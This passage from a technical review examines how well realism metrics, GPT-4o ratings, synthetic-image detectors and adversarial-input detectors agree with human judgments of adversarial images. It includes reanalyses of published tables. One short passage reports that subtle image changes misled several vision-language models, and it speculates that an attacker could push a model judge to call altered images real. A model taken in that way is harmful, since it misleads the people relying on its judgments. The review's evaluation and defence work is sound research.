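| DiffAttack | −1.386 | 21 | 696 | 0.408 | 0.391 | 1,341 |
| cAdv | −1.674 | 19 | 548 | 0.074 | 0.299 | 914 |
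| Natural Color Fool | −1.687 | 31 | 147 | 0.067 | 0.346 | 2,735 |

Natural Color Fool has the best combined score by a wide margin but the lowest human rating. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) ranks all six attacks in exactly the reverse of the human order. Fazlija and colleagues call Natural Color Fool's low FID "especially alarming" because FID is the usual evidence of realism. They say their results reinforce an earlier and much larger study of ordinary generators.

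### The earlier study of ordinary generators

*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) compared 17 automatic metrics with human judgments of images from 41 models, including GANs and diffusion models. Stein and colleagues generated 100,000 images with each model. More than 1,000 paid participants judged single images as real or fake in a version of Zhou and colleagues' untimed test, giving 207,000 answers in total.

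No common metric based on Inception features correlated strongly with people's error rate, except on the small images of CIFAR-10. Diffusion models usually fooled people most often, but GANs often had the better FID. The exception was faces, where the two did about equally well. Precision wasn't reliable either.

FID also rewards variety, so diffusion models could in principle have scored worse because their images were too alike. Stein and colleagues measured variety within each ImageNet class and found that GigaGAN, a large GAN, matched the variety of real photographs less closely than most diffusion models did, yet had a better FID. They also checked whether people were calling pictures fake just because they were unusual. An average of 13 people had judged each real photograph, and they didn't make more mistakes on the rarer ones.

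They propose keeping the Fréchet formula but replacing Inception with DINOv2, which made the distance agree again with people's judgements. SwAV and a small version of CLIP, alternatives like those Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had used to check FID, did less well. A larger version of CLIP did better.

This makes the SCOOTER result more puzzling than Fazlija and colleagues suggest. They used the recommended remedy, DINOv2 features with the Fréchet formula, and the resulting order was still the reverse of the human one. Either the remedy doesn't work on these attacks or something else went wrong in the comparison.

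### Small sets explain much of the reversal

The number of images is a likely cause of the disagreement. Fazlija and colleagues appear to have scored only images that fooled the victim model, which left 241 for AdvPP and about 2,735 for Natural Color Fool. They don't state the set sizes for these measures, so these counts are calculated from the success rates. Small sets inflate a Fréchet distance, and the attacks people found hardest to spot tended to have the fewest successes, so set size alone could make subtle attacks score badly.

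A rough calculation, which isn't in the paper, supports this. If small-sample bias were the only cause and followed the $K/N$ rule of Chong and Forsyth, multiplying each distance by its number of images would give roughly the same answer every time:

| Attack | Fréchet distance × number of images |
| --- | --- |
| Natural Color Fool | 402,000 |
| AdvPP | 449,000 |
| cAdv | 501,000 |
| SemanticAdv | 561,000 |
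| DiffAttack | 933,000 |
| ACA | 1,007,000 |

These products differ by a factor of only 2.5, compared with almost 13 for the distances. AdvPP and Natural Color Fool, which had the worst and best distances, have products only 12% apart. The $K/N$ rule is unreliable for sets as small as AdvPP's, so the order of the products is uncertain.

The kernel distance results are consistent with this. The standard estimate of that distance doesn't have this bias, and it is by far the highest for DiffAttack and ACA, the two attacks with the largest products. Stein and colleagues found that Fréchet and kernel distances ranked generators in essentially the same order, but in the SCOOTER data the rank correlation between the two is −0.43. Large sets of images would probably not produce such a conflict.

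AdvPP's 241 images can also show at most 241 of the roughly 1,000 classes in the full collection of photographs, so they would differ from it even if the attack had changed nothing. A simple control would be to calculate the distance between the full collection and the 241 untouched originals. Another would be to draw 241 images from every attack. Fazlija and colleagues have published the images, so other researchers could do both.

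AdvPP's reported coverage of 98.3% doesn't fit the inferred set sizes. Its density is 1.394, which with five neighbours means that each attacked image falls into about seven photographs' neighbourhoods on average. At that rate, 241 images could reach at most about 1,680 of the 2,966 photographs, or 57%. For this measure, at least, the software must have used fewer photographs or more attacked images. If the Fréchet distances also included failed attempts, the small-sample explanation would be much weaker, but it would then be odd for the distances to follow the number of successes so closely.

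### What remains after allowing for set size

SemanticAdv and AdvPP are the top two attacks by kernel distance and also got the highest human ratings. But Natural Color Fool comes third by kernel distance, ahead of ACA and DiffAttack, although people rated it last. Over the six attacks, the rank correlation between kernel distance and human ratings is 0.43, or 0.20 if the attacks are ordered by the gap between their ratings and those of clean images. With six attacks, either figure could easily be due to chance.

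All three recolouring attacks have low kernel distances, possibly because DINOv2 is less sensitive to changes in colour. Its training includes recoloured copies of images, and Stein and colleagues note that networks trained to match strongly altered copies of an image can become less sensitive to those alterations. A network that is insensitive to colour is poorly suited to measuring the realism of an attack that turns a lizard red. Stein and colleagues endorse DINOv2, but their generators rarely produced such unnatural colours, so their endorsement may not extend to recolouring attacks.

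Some of DiffAttack's high kernel distance may also come from resizing, because the attack worked at 224 by 224 pixels while the photographs kept their original dimensions.

Without the Fréchet distance, Natural Color Fool would still lead SemanticAdv by 26 points to 20, so small-sample bias in that measure doesn't explain Natural Color Fool's combined score. Recall and coverage also contribute to the score, and both can be higher for an attack that succeeded on nearly every photograph, because most photographs then have an altered version in the other set. If all three measures are removed, the two attacks tie at 16.

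The points system ignores the size of the differences. Coverage runs only from 0.965 to 0.998, but first place is worth five points more than last. The kernel distance varies tenfold and carries the same weight. High density isn't always a good sign. DiffAttack has the highest by far, at 6.33, so its average image falls into more than 30 photographs' neighbourhoods, but it also has the worst kernel and sliced Wasserstein distances. Its images may be bunched together in a crowded part of the feature space, which would raise density without making them more realistic.

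So the exact reversal probably results largely from unequal sets, but a weaker form of Fazlija and colleagues' conclusion holds. None of the eight measures reproduces the human ranking, even approximately.

### Full-reference scores against ratings of single images

Averages over a few attacks can hide agreement about individual images. Fazlija and colleagues therefore also compared each image's average human rating with 15 full-reference scores. They call TOPIQ the most consistent of these. The table gives its rank correlation with the ratings, along with the best result that any of the 15 scores achieved. The ratings per image are the total number of ratings divided by the number of images rated:

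| Attack | Ratings per image | TOPIQ | Best of 15 scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SemanticAdv | 8.8 | 0.459 | 0.459 (TOPIQ) |
| DiffAttack | 2.2 | 0.267 | 0.267 (TOPIQ) |
| ACA | 2.3 | 0.135 | 0.135 (TOPIQ) |
| Natural Color Fool | 1.7 | 0.127 | 0.149 (PSNR) |
| AdvPP | 10.4 | 0.097 | 0.097 (TOPIQ) |
| cAdv | 3.4 | −0.057 | 0.169 (PieAPP) |

PieAPP is a score trained on people's choices between pairs of distorted images.

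A correlation of 0.459 is moderately useful, but a researcher couldn't have known beforehand that TOPIQ would work for SemanticAdv and fail for cAdv, which also changes colours. The figures in the last column are also slightly inflated, because picking the best of 15 scores favours lucky ones.

The low correlations aren't entirely the scores' fault. Most of the images had only two or three ratings, and an average of two people's opinions is noisy. If $R$ is the share of the variation in average ratings that comes from the images and not from the choice of raters, the correlation that researchers observe is roughly

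$$\rho_{\text{observed}} \approx \rho_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R}$$

With $R = 0.4$, a true correlation of 0.46 would be measured as 0.29, about what TOPIQ achieved for DiffAttack. In addition, Natural Color Fool's ratings vary too little for any score to predict them well, because their average is close to the bottom of the scale.

Noise in the ratings can't explain the result for AdvPP, however. Its images had about ten ratings each, more than SemanticAdv's, and no automatic score got above 0.097, which is not significantly different from zero with 241 images. A good automatic score would be most useful for AdvPP, because people were often unsure about its images.

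The measures disagree partly because they assess different things. A full-reference score measures how much an image has changed from its original, but most SCOOTER participants rated images without ever seeing the originals. This can explain why ACA has the lowest TOPIQ score of the six attacks but a better human rating than DiffAttack. A redrawn picture can differ from its original in every detail and still show few signs of editing.

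### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text, can do the same rating task as a human participant. Fazlija and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o instructions adapted from their human study and had it rate images one at a time from −2 to +2, returning only a number. Rating 2,966 images cost about $4.90, compared with about $293 for a human study of one attack.

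The last column below gives the share of clean images that GPT-4o rated as real and the share of attacked images that it rated as modified. An answer of "unsure" counts as a mistake in both cases.

| Images | People's mean rating | GPT-4o's mean rating | GPT-4o correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean photographs | 0.873 | 1.807 | 95.8% |
| AdvPP | −0.519 | 0.498 | 29.5% |
| SemanticAdv | −1.063 | −0.905 | 89.1% |
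| ACA | −1.155 | −0.628 | 61.4% |
| DiffAttack | −1.386 | −1.510 | 88.7% |
| cAdv | −1.674 | −1.409 | 90.2% |
| Natural Color Fool | −1.687 | −1.502 | 94.7% |

GPT-4o detected most of the obvious edits but only 29% of AdvPP's images. On average, it rated AdvPP's images closer to real than to modified, while people rated them closer to modified.

GPT-4o is much better at ranking whole attacks. Its ratings have a rank correlation of 0.77 with people's ratings across the six attacks, compared with 0.43 for the best of the eight automatic measures. Even for AdvPP, its average rating is 1.31 points below its average for clean photographs, a slightly larger gap than the 1.11 points in the human study. By the SCOOTER margin of 0.2, all six attacks would be rejected based on GPT-4o's ratings, as they were based on people's.

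GPT-4o's ratings are also easier to compare across experiments than human ratings. People became more suspicious of clean photographs when the attacks were subtle. GPT-4o rated every image separately, so one set of ratings for the clean photographs can serve as the baseline for every attack.

Fazlija and colleagues recommend GPT-4o only as a first screen before a human study, which seems right. If it rates an attack's images far below clean photographs, the attack is probably visible to people as well. If it rates them about the same, a human study is still necessary, because GPT-4o tends to miss subtle edits. In this test, it rated no attack's images close to clean photographs, so there is no evidence about how often such a rating would be wrong.

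GPT-4o is now several generations old, and newer models may be better at spotting edits, but they can still be fooled about what an image shows. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used publicly available CLIP models to make subtle changes to images. The altered images also misled GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2, which gave confident answers about the wrong content.

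Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether these models can tell real photographs from altered ones, but their results make it plausible that an attacker could also push a model towards answering "definitely real", particularly if the attack's objective included the judge's rating. Researchers who use a newer model as a judge could check for this by having people rate a random sample of the images it accepts.

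## Whether synthetic-image detectors flag them

Very few studies have run synthetic-image detectors on adversarial images, and their results conflict. In a 2024 test, the DIRE detector separated DiffAttack's images from photographs fairly well. In a 2025 test, a DIRE detector missed more than 95% of adversarial images, although it flagged nearly all of the benign images from the same generator. The first test didn't include benign generated images for comparison, and the second used attacks on game-playing programs rather than image classifiers.

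### How the detectors work

**Networks trained on generator artefacts** learn from labelled examples of real and generated images. *AdaptPrompt* (2025) describes an early one, a ResNet-50 trained on 720,000 images, half of them photographs and half generated by a GAN called ProGAN. A GAN builds a picture by repeatedly enlarging a small grid, which leaves a faint periodic pattern, and the network also detected this pattern in images from other GANs. GAN-trained detectors do much worse on images from diffusion models, whose traces look more like broadband noise. A network that has learned to associate fakes with one pattern tends to classify everything else as real, so an unflagged image may still be a fake of an unfamiliar kind. A newer detector, Corvi, is also a ResNet-50, but it preserves fine detail by skipping the usual early shrinking of the image.

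**Classifiers on CLIP features** are small models trained on the output of an unmodified CLIP network. *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (Mavali, Ricker and colleagues, 2024) describes UnivFD, which trains only a single linear layer, and suggests that such detectors generalise well because the fixed features keep them from overfitting to one generator's artefacts.

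**Reconstruction tests** check how well a generative model can reproduce the image. *DIRE for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2023) starts from the observation that a diffusion model reproduces diffusion output more closely than it reproduces photographs. Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Fragile Reconstruction*, define the three best-known versions:

- DIRE runs the diffusion process backwards from the image $x$ to noise and then forwards again to a copy $\hat{x}$. A classifier then judges the pixel differences $|x - \hat{x}|$.
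- LaRE² adds noise to the image's compressed encoding and measures how well the model predicts that noise in a single step.
- AEROBLADE skips the diffusion process. It passes the image through the autoencoder of a system such as Stable Diffusion, which consists of an encoder $E$ and a decoder $D$, and computes $\text{LPIPS}(x, D(E(x)))$. A low value suggests a generated image.

A weakness of these tests is that a blurred photograph has little fine detail to lose, so it can also have a low reconstruction error.

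### Four groups of images

A detection rate for adversarial images means little by itself, because the detector may be responding to the generator and not to the attack. Separating the two takes four groups of images:

| Group | Processing | Extra processing compared with the row above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean photographs | Camera and file compression | – |
| Photographs encoded and decoded, no attack | Autoencoder | Autoencoder |
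| Benign output | Denoising and autoencoder | Denoising |
| Adversarial images from the same generator | Denoising with the attack, and autoencoder | Attack |

For an attack that generates images from scratch, the benign output should be generated from the same prompts and starting noise. For an attack that edits a photograph, the benign output should be the same photograph, partly noised and then denoised without the attack.

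If a paper reports only how often a detector flags clean photographs and attack images, readers can't tell whether the attack itself caused the detections. Suppose a detector flags 5% of clean photographs and 90% of an editing attack's images. If it also flags 88% of photographs that were only encoded and decoded, nearly all of the 90% comes from the autoencoder. If it flags only 10% of those and 12% of benign edits, the attack itself left the trace. If it flags 99% of benign edits, the attack made the images slightly harder to detect.

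All four groups also need the same image size and file format. Pandey (2026) reports in *Déjà VAE* that every real image in Chameleon, a benchmark of images from the web, is exactly 500 pixels wide, but only one of the 11,170 generated images is. A detector could therefore get a nearly perfect score by measuring the width. In the GenImage benchmark, the photographs are JPEG files and the generated images are PNG files. An attack paper could easily repeat this mistake by comparing ImageNet's JPEG photographs with adversarial images saved as PNGs at 224 by 224 pixels.

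### Tests on adversarial images

No published study seems to report all four groups for images aimed at an object or face classifier. The most direct evidence is in *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024). It tests four synthetic-image detectors on attacked photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, mainly as a comparison for the paper's own adversarial-input detector. Two of the five attacks, DiffAttack and Diff-PGD, use diffusion models, and the other three, CDA, TTP and M3D, use GANs.

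The scores are AUROCs. An AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a random adversarial image a higher "fake" score than a random photograph, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Detector | CDA | TTP | M3D | DiffAttack | Diff-PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNN-Detection (generator artefacts) | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| LGrad (generator artefacts) | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
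| Universal-Detector (CLIP features) | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| DIRE (reconstruction) | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

CNN-Detection does worse on the diffusion attacks than on the GAN attacks, as expected of a network trained on GAN images. Its 0.40 for DiffAttack means it usually rated the photograph as more likely to be synthetic than the attacked image.

DIRE's scores are high but oddly almost identical across five attacks that work in quite different ways, including three that don't use a diffusion model. Wang and colleagues suggest that DIRE's reliance on reconstruction error makes it robust here. DIRE may instead have picked up something that all the attacked files shared and the photographs lacked, such as a file format or resizing. Retraining the detectors on adversarial images could also affect the scores, but the main text doesn't specify whether this was done.

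The paper gives no thresholds or detection rates. If the scores for photographs and attacked images followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.91 would catch about 60% of attacked images while flagging 5% of photographs, and one with an AUROC of 0.55 would catch about 7%. The comparison also includes no encoded-and-decoded photographs and no benign output, so even the CLIP detector's 0.92 on DiffAttack can't be attributed to the attack.

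An earlier paper with the same lead author, *Detecting Adversarial Faces Using Only Real Face Self-Perturbations* (Wang, Xian and colleagues, 2023), tested two detectors of GAN-made faces on two GAN attacks against face recognition. The detectors had AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.62 on Adv-Makeup, and 0.88 and 0.65 on AMT-GAN. The researchers think that GANs built for attacks may leave different fingerprints from GANs that make ordinary fake faces. A simpler explanation for the Adv-Makeup results is that the attack generates only a patch, so most of the picture is still a photograph. The 0.88 may overstate that detector's performance, because it had trained on the same collection of faces that the attack altered. Both papers mention 1,000 adversarial images per attack in their tests of noise attacks, but give no separate count for the generative attacks.

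The only direct comparison between benign and attacked output comes from video games. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces SHIFT, which uses a diffusion model to feed false frames to a game-playing program. One version adds a car that isn't there, for example. The researchers trained a DIRE classifier on real frames and benign diffusion frames, then ran it on frames from both versions of the attack:

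| Game | Benign output flagged | SHIFT-O frames flagged | SHIFT-I frames flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | 97.6% | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| Freeway | 95.5% | 4.2% | 4.7% |

They conjecture that steering the generator pushes the frames away from what the diffusion model would normally produce, so the model reconstructs them poorly, as it does real frames. The classifier's training could also contribute. It included only two kinds of frame, so the classifier may have labeled the attacked frames real because they didn't resemble the fakes it was trained on.

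The test used greyscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels, and the researchers call it an initial investigation. They report no image counts, threshold or false-alarm rate for real frames. Still, the drop from over 95% to under 5% is large enough to show that a detector that works on a generator's benign output may not work on its adversarial images, even when the attacker wasn't trying to fool that detector.

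### What to expect from other evidence

Studies of ordinary generated images cover some of the missing groups. None of these studies tested adversarial images, so applying their results to adversarial images is inference.

The best evidence on the autoencoder comes from Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*. They studied inpainting, in which a diffusion model repaints one region of a photograph. The autoencoder usually processes the whole picture, including the parts that nobody meant to change. To find out which change the detectors were picking up, they also tested edited photographs that kept the camera's pixels everywhere outside the repainted region. The table gives the share of images that each detector flagged. The figures for clean photographs are calculated from the published precision and recall:

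| Detector | Clean photographs | Edited, whole picture decoded | Edited, only the region generated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corvi (generator artefacts) | 0.5% | 89.0% | 11.4% |
| UnivFD (CLIP features) | 5% | 15.9% | 15.4% |
| C2P-CLIP (CLIP features) | 27% | 66.0% | 38.1% |
| DDA (trained on autoencoder copies) | 3% | 97.9% | 19.5% |
| Hive (commercial) | 0.6% | 83.4% | 10.2% |
| Sightengine (commercial) | 1% | 86.2% | 12.0% |

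The academic detectors were tested on up to 30,000 sets of matched images, and the commercial ones on 1,000 images each. Most of the detectors responded to the autoencoder's effect on the background, not to the repainted content. When Nebioglu and colleagues passed real photographs through the autoencoder and changed nothing else, the Corvi detector flagged 91% of them, about the same share as after inpainting.

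DiffAttack and ACA also decode the whole picture with Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, so a detector like Corvi would probably flag most of their images even if the attack had changed nothing. UnivFD would probably miss most of them if the autoencoder had left the only traces. However, the CLIP detector reached an AUROC of 0.92 on DiffAttack, compared with UnivFD's 0.63 on inpainted photographs. The denoising or the attack may have changed features that the autoencoder does not, but the evidence is weak because the two tests used different images and perhaps different file handling.

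How often a detector flags encoded-and-decoded photographs also depends on its training. Pandey found that classifiers trained on generated images flagged only 15–25% of these copies. Classifiers trained on the copies flagged 50% when they used the last layer of the DINOv3 network, and 98% when they used its intermediate layers. Some newer detectors are deliberately trained on such copies. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), for instance, pairs each photograph with its autoencoder copy and labels the copy as fake. A high detection rate from such a detector is almost no evidence about an editing attack, because the detector is trained to flag copies even when no attack was applied.

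For from-scratch attacks, the exact autoencoder matters a great deal. Pandey measured how far an image $v$ moves in DINOv3's feature space $\phi$ when an autoencoder copies it to $R(v)$:

$$s(v) = -\log\left(1 - \cos(\phi(v), \phi(R(v)))\right)$$

Generated images should differ less from their copies than photographs do, and so score higher. A similarity of 0.99 between the features of an image and its copy gives a score of 4.6, while a similarity of 0.97, which is three times as far from 1, gives 3.5. With a threshold that flagged 5% of photographs, this test caught 94–100% of images from four versions of Stable Diffusion when it used the generator's own decoder, but 7–42% when it used a nearly identical version of the decoder.

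A diffusion attack that changes only the encoding still passes the result through the normal decoder. AEROBLADE and Pandey's test should therefore flag many of its images if they use the right decoder and nobody has processed the files since. The SHIFT result doesn't directly contradict this, because its diffusion model generates pixels without an autoencoder, and DIRE tests the whole denoising process, which the attack disturbs. But the autoencoder could fail to reproduce a heavily altered encoding well, and then these tests could fail too.

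GAN attacks need a different detector, since *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026) reports that LaRE² and AEROBLADE failed to generalise to images from three GANs. The 2018 attack by Song and colleagues searches for a latent code but doesn't change the generator, so the layers that leave periodic patterns work as usual. A detector trained on that GAN's benign images would probably flag the adversarial images about as often as the benign ones. This would be easy to test, and could be wrong if the search finds unusual codes that produce unusual artefacts.

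### Compression and resizing

Most of these rates come from fairly clean files, but websites usually shrink and compress the pictures people upload. Mavali and colleagues simulated this for four detectors, including Corvi and UnivFD. Their medium setting shrinks an image to 75% of its size and saves it as a JPEG at quality 50. The high setting blurs it, shrinks it to half its size, saves it at quality 20 and adds noise. The average AUROC was 87.5% on the original files and fell to as low as 66.6% after this processing, with no attack on the detectors.

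Pandey's results suggest that image processing affects the faintest traces most. His detector trained on photographs and their copies caught 87.5% of GenImage's generated images while flagging 5% of photographs. A single resize followed by JPEG compression, or a mild blur, reduced the performance of his trained detectors by 19 to 27 percentage points. The performance of a detector that relied on higher-level features fell by at most 8 points.

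Degraded photographs also cause false alarms. Pandey included blurred photographs, labelled as real, in the training data. When trained without them, the detector flagged 13–40% of degraded photographs as synthetic. This could be a problem for tests on ImageNet's lower-quality photographs.

The way researchers match image sizes can change which detector scores higher. On the Synthbuster benchmark, Pandey's detector scored 4.4 points higher than one trained on 162,000 generated images when he shrank the real photographs to match the generated ones, but 9.7 points lower when he cropped them instead. A ranking of attacks by detection rate could be just as sensitive to this choice, especially if the attacks produce images of different sizes.

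Attackers can also fool the detectors themselves, as both Mavali and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues found.

### Flagged images that look real

A synthetic-image detector estimates where an image came from, so a flag doesn't mean the image looks unreal. Photographs that have only been encoded and decoded show this most clearly. Pandey describes these copies as looking identical to the originals, and in the ACA paper they scored almost the same as the originals on five quality measures, yet the Corvi detector flags 91% of them.

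*Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) summarises research in which people mostly used meaning and physical plausibility, while detectors used subtle statistical patterns and often struggled with oddities in the scene. A detector may therefore miss a sixth finger that a person would notice, but pick up a change in the finest noise that the person would miss.

The autoencoder leaves some signs that people can see, such as a slight distortion around an eye. Nebioglu and colleagues asked 153 people to judge edited photographs, and people were right 63.8% of the time when the autoencoder had processed the whole picture and 56.2% when the background kept its original pixels. The Corvi detector was far more accurate, getting 94.2% right on pictures with processed backgrounds.

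SemanticAdv only recolours a photograph, without using a generator to decode the image, so there is probably little for a synthetic-image detector to detect. People in the SCOOTER study still tended to rate its images as modified.

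## Whether adversarial-input detectors flag them

Researchers designed most adversarial-input detectors to catch faint pixel noise, and their results on generated attacks have been mixed. In the main published test, a detector that is nearly perfect on noise attacks did slightly worse than guessing on DiffAttack's images. A newer detector, designed with generated attacks in mind, reached an AUROC of 0.92. That test compared attacked images only with photographs, so the score may partly reflect traces of the diffusion model rather than of the attack.

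### True positives, false positives and AUROC

A detector gives each image a score and flags those above a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial images it flags, and the false positive rate, or false-alarm rate, is the share of clean images it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

Suppose a detector gives three adversarial images scores of 3, 6 and 9, and three clean images scores of 1, 2 and 7. A threshold of 5 catches two adversarial images and flags one clean image. A threshold of 8 flags no clean images but catches only one adversarial image.

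AUROC is the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate across all thresholds. In the example, the adversarial image has the higher score in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.78. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for synthetic-image detectors, notes that an AUROC of 0 means the ranking is inverted. A value far below 0.5 therefore means that the detector's scores separate the two kinds of image but rank them in the wrong order.

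### How the detectors work

Feature squeezing compares the victim's answers before and after simplifying the image. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) argues that images carry far more detail than a classifier needs, which gives attackers room to work. The method reduces the colour depth or smooths the picture, and then measures how much the victim's class probabilities $f$ change:

$$\text{score}(x) = \max_j \lVert f(x) - f(s_j(x)) \rVert_1$$

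Each $s_j$ is one way of simplifying the image. If squeezing a clean photograph changes the probability of "dog" from 0.90 to 0.85 and of "cat" from 0.10 to 0.15, the score is 0.1. If squeezing an attacked photograph of a dog changes the probability of "cat" from 0.90 to 0.20 and of "dog" from 0.10 to 0.80, the score is 1.4.

*Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that the same idea detected Carlini/Wagner, a strong noise attack, with 98.80% accuracy on handwritten digits and 87.50% on CIFAR-10. Detection works when the wrong label depends on fine detail that squeezing erases. If a generative edit gives a dog cat-like fur and pointed ears, both remain visible after the colour depth is reduced. The classifier under attack may then assign the same wrong label before and after squeezing, which keeps the detection score low.

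Other detectors measure where an image lies relative to clean ones. Natural images occupy only a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel combinations. *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models* (Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem, 2025) defines an image's local intrinsic dimension (LID) as the dimension of the manifold it belongs to. One way to estimate LID is to measure how quickly the number of neighbouring images grows with the search radius. Doubling the radius finds four times as many neighbours on a two-dimensional surface and 1,024 times as many on a ten-dimensional one.

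Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) detectors estimate how many dimensions are needed to describe the features around an example inside a classifier, then use a simple model trained on natural and adversarial examples to tell the two apart. *Protego* (2025) explains that adversarial examples often need more dimensions than normal ones. That makes sense for noise, which can push an image away from the surface where natural images lie in almost any direction, but an edit made inside a generator has fewer directions available.

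The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features $z$ are from the nearest class of clean images, allowing for how much each class normally varies:

$$d(z) = \min_k\, (z - \mu_k)^{T}\, \Sigma_k^{-1}\, (z - \mu_k)$$

Here $\mu_k$ and $\Sigma_k$ are the average and covariance of class $k$. Suppose clean cat images have a standard deviation of 1 on one feature and 10 on another, and the two features are uncorrelated. Moving five units from the average along the first feature adds 25 to the distance, while moving five units along the second adds 0.25. An influential 2018 version used one covariance for all classes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, estimate a separate covariance for each class, using a method that tolerates some bad data.

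This score detects attacked images only if their features fall outside every class, because it measures distance to the nearest class, whether or not that class is correct. If an attack moves a dog image's features in among those of typical cats, the image scores as an ordinary cat.

EPS-AD, short for expected perturbation score, uses a diffusion model to detect adversarial images. At many noise levels, the model estimates which direction of change would make the picture more probable as a natural image. EPS-AD averages these estimates and measures how far the result is from the same average for clean photographs. It assumes that an attack makes a picture less typical of what the diffusion model learned. DiffAttack uses a diffusion model to keep its images looking natural, so they may lack the difference that EPS-AD measures.

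### Attacks that stay close to natural images

Evidence from simpler generators supports this worry. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) searched for adversarial examples inside a generative model and found that they lay closer to the surface of natural data than ordinary adversarial examples. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) used generative models to approximate attacks that stay on this surface, and found that they succeeded more often than attacks that leave it.

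No detector of unusual images can catch every unrestricted adversarial example. An attacker could generate 10,000 ordinary images without steering and keep the ones the victim misclassifies. Each would be a valid unrestricted adversarial example and also ordinary benign output. *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2018) makes a similar point about natural images near a given photograph. Attacks of this kind are impossible to rule out, because no classifier can do better than its own error rate. The images lie near the boundaries between classes, so a model that reports its uncertainty well might still flag them, but it would be flagging hard images regardless of whether an attacker made them.

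### Results on generated attacks

*Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery*, whose tests of synthetic-image detectors appeared in the previous section, was mainly about a new adversarial-input detector. Wang and colleagues train it without real examples of the attacks it has to catch:

1. Run FGSM, a one-step noise attack, to make 1,000 samples of noise, and fit a Gaussian to them.
2. For each batch of training images, shift the Gaussian's average and covariance at random, and draw new noise from it.
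3. Keep this noise only at sharp edges within the parts of the picture that stand out or that matter most to a classifier.
4. Add it to half of the photographs, and train a network to distinguish them from the other half.

The third step is there because generative attacks tend to concentrate their changes in detailed, prominent areas. SPAD, the main rival, comes from the same lead author's earlier work on faces and also trains on altered copies of real images. These are the AUROCs, with the range over eight noise attacks in the second column:

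| Detector | Noise attacks | CDA | TTP | M3D | DiffAttack | Diff-PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EPS-AD | 0.99–1.00 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| SPAD | 0.98–0.99 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Perturbation Forgery | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

All three detectors do worse on the diffusion attacks than on noise, and the share of attacked images they catch falls by more than the AUROCs suggest. If scores follow bell curves, as the previous section assumed, and each detector wrongly flags 5% of photographs, Perturbation Forgery would catch about 97% of attacked images on one noise attack, where its AUROC was 0.993, and about 64% on DiffAttack, where it was 0.92. EPS-AD would catch 4% of DiffAttack's images, a smaller share than the photographs it wrongly flagged.

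EPS-AD's AUROC on Diff-PGD is 0.15, which means it rates the attacked image as more natural than the photograph in 85% of pairs. Wang and colleagues say that detectors like this one have trouble picking up the uneven noise from generative attacks. That would explain a score near 0.5, but not one near 0. The low score is probably because Diff-PGD passes its images through a diffusion model, which makes them more typical by a diffusion model's standards than a real photograph with sensor noise and odd lighting. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.85 on Diff-PGD, but the reversed detector would miss nearly all of the noise attacks.

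Perturbation Forgery also did well on two GAN attacks against face recognition, with AUROCs of 0.98 on Adv-Makeup and 0.92 on AMT-GAN. It takes about 5 seconds per 100 images, compared with 397 for EPS-AD.

But the theory behind the detector does not really cover unrestricted attacks. Wang and colleagues argue that the noise from all attacks under the same norm has a similar distribution, so training on enough variations of FGSM noise should cover the rest. DiffAttack isn't limited by a norm, and an image generated from scratch has no original from which to calculate the noise. The good result on DiffAttack is therefore an experimental finding that doesn't follow from the theory. The five generative attacks in the table all start from photographs, so the table has no results for from-scratch attacks such as AdvDiff.

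### Responding to the attack or to the generator

Wang and colleagues' test doesn't include the generator's benign output, which is needed for the four-group comparison in the previous section, so it can't separate the effect of the attack from that of the generator.

The generator may matter. DIRE, a synthetic-image detector that was not designed to find attacks, scored 0.91 on both diffusion attacks in the same test, only about 0.01 below Perturbation Forgery. The task may therefore mostly be to recognise images that have been through some kind of processing.

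One of the paper's experiments supports this. When Wang and colleagues stopped restricting the training noise to sharp edges, the AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.52 on DiffAttack and to 0.55 on Diff-PGD. The detector evidently depends on fine irregularities around edges. An attack could leave these, but a diffusion model's autoencoder could also leave them without an attack.

*Detecting Images Generated by Deep Diffusion Models using their Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2023) uses multiLID, a method developed to detect adversarial examples, to detect ordinary diffusion images. If an LID detector flags an AdvDiff image, it may therefore be only because the image is synthetic. On a website where many people upload generated images for harmless reasons, such a detector would flag all of them.

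Researchers could find out by also running these detectors on benign output, as *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* did with DIRE.

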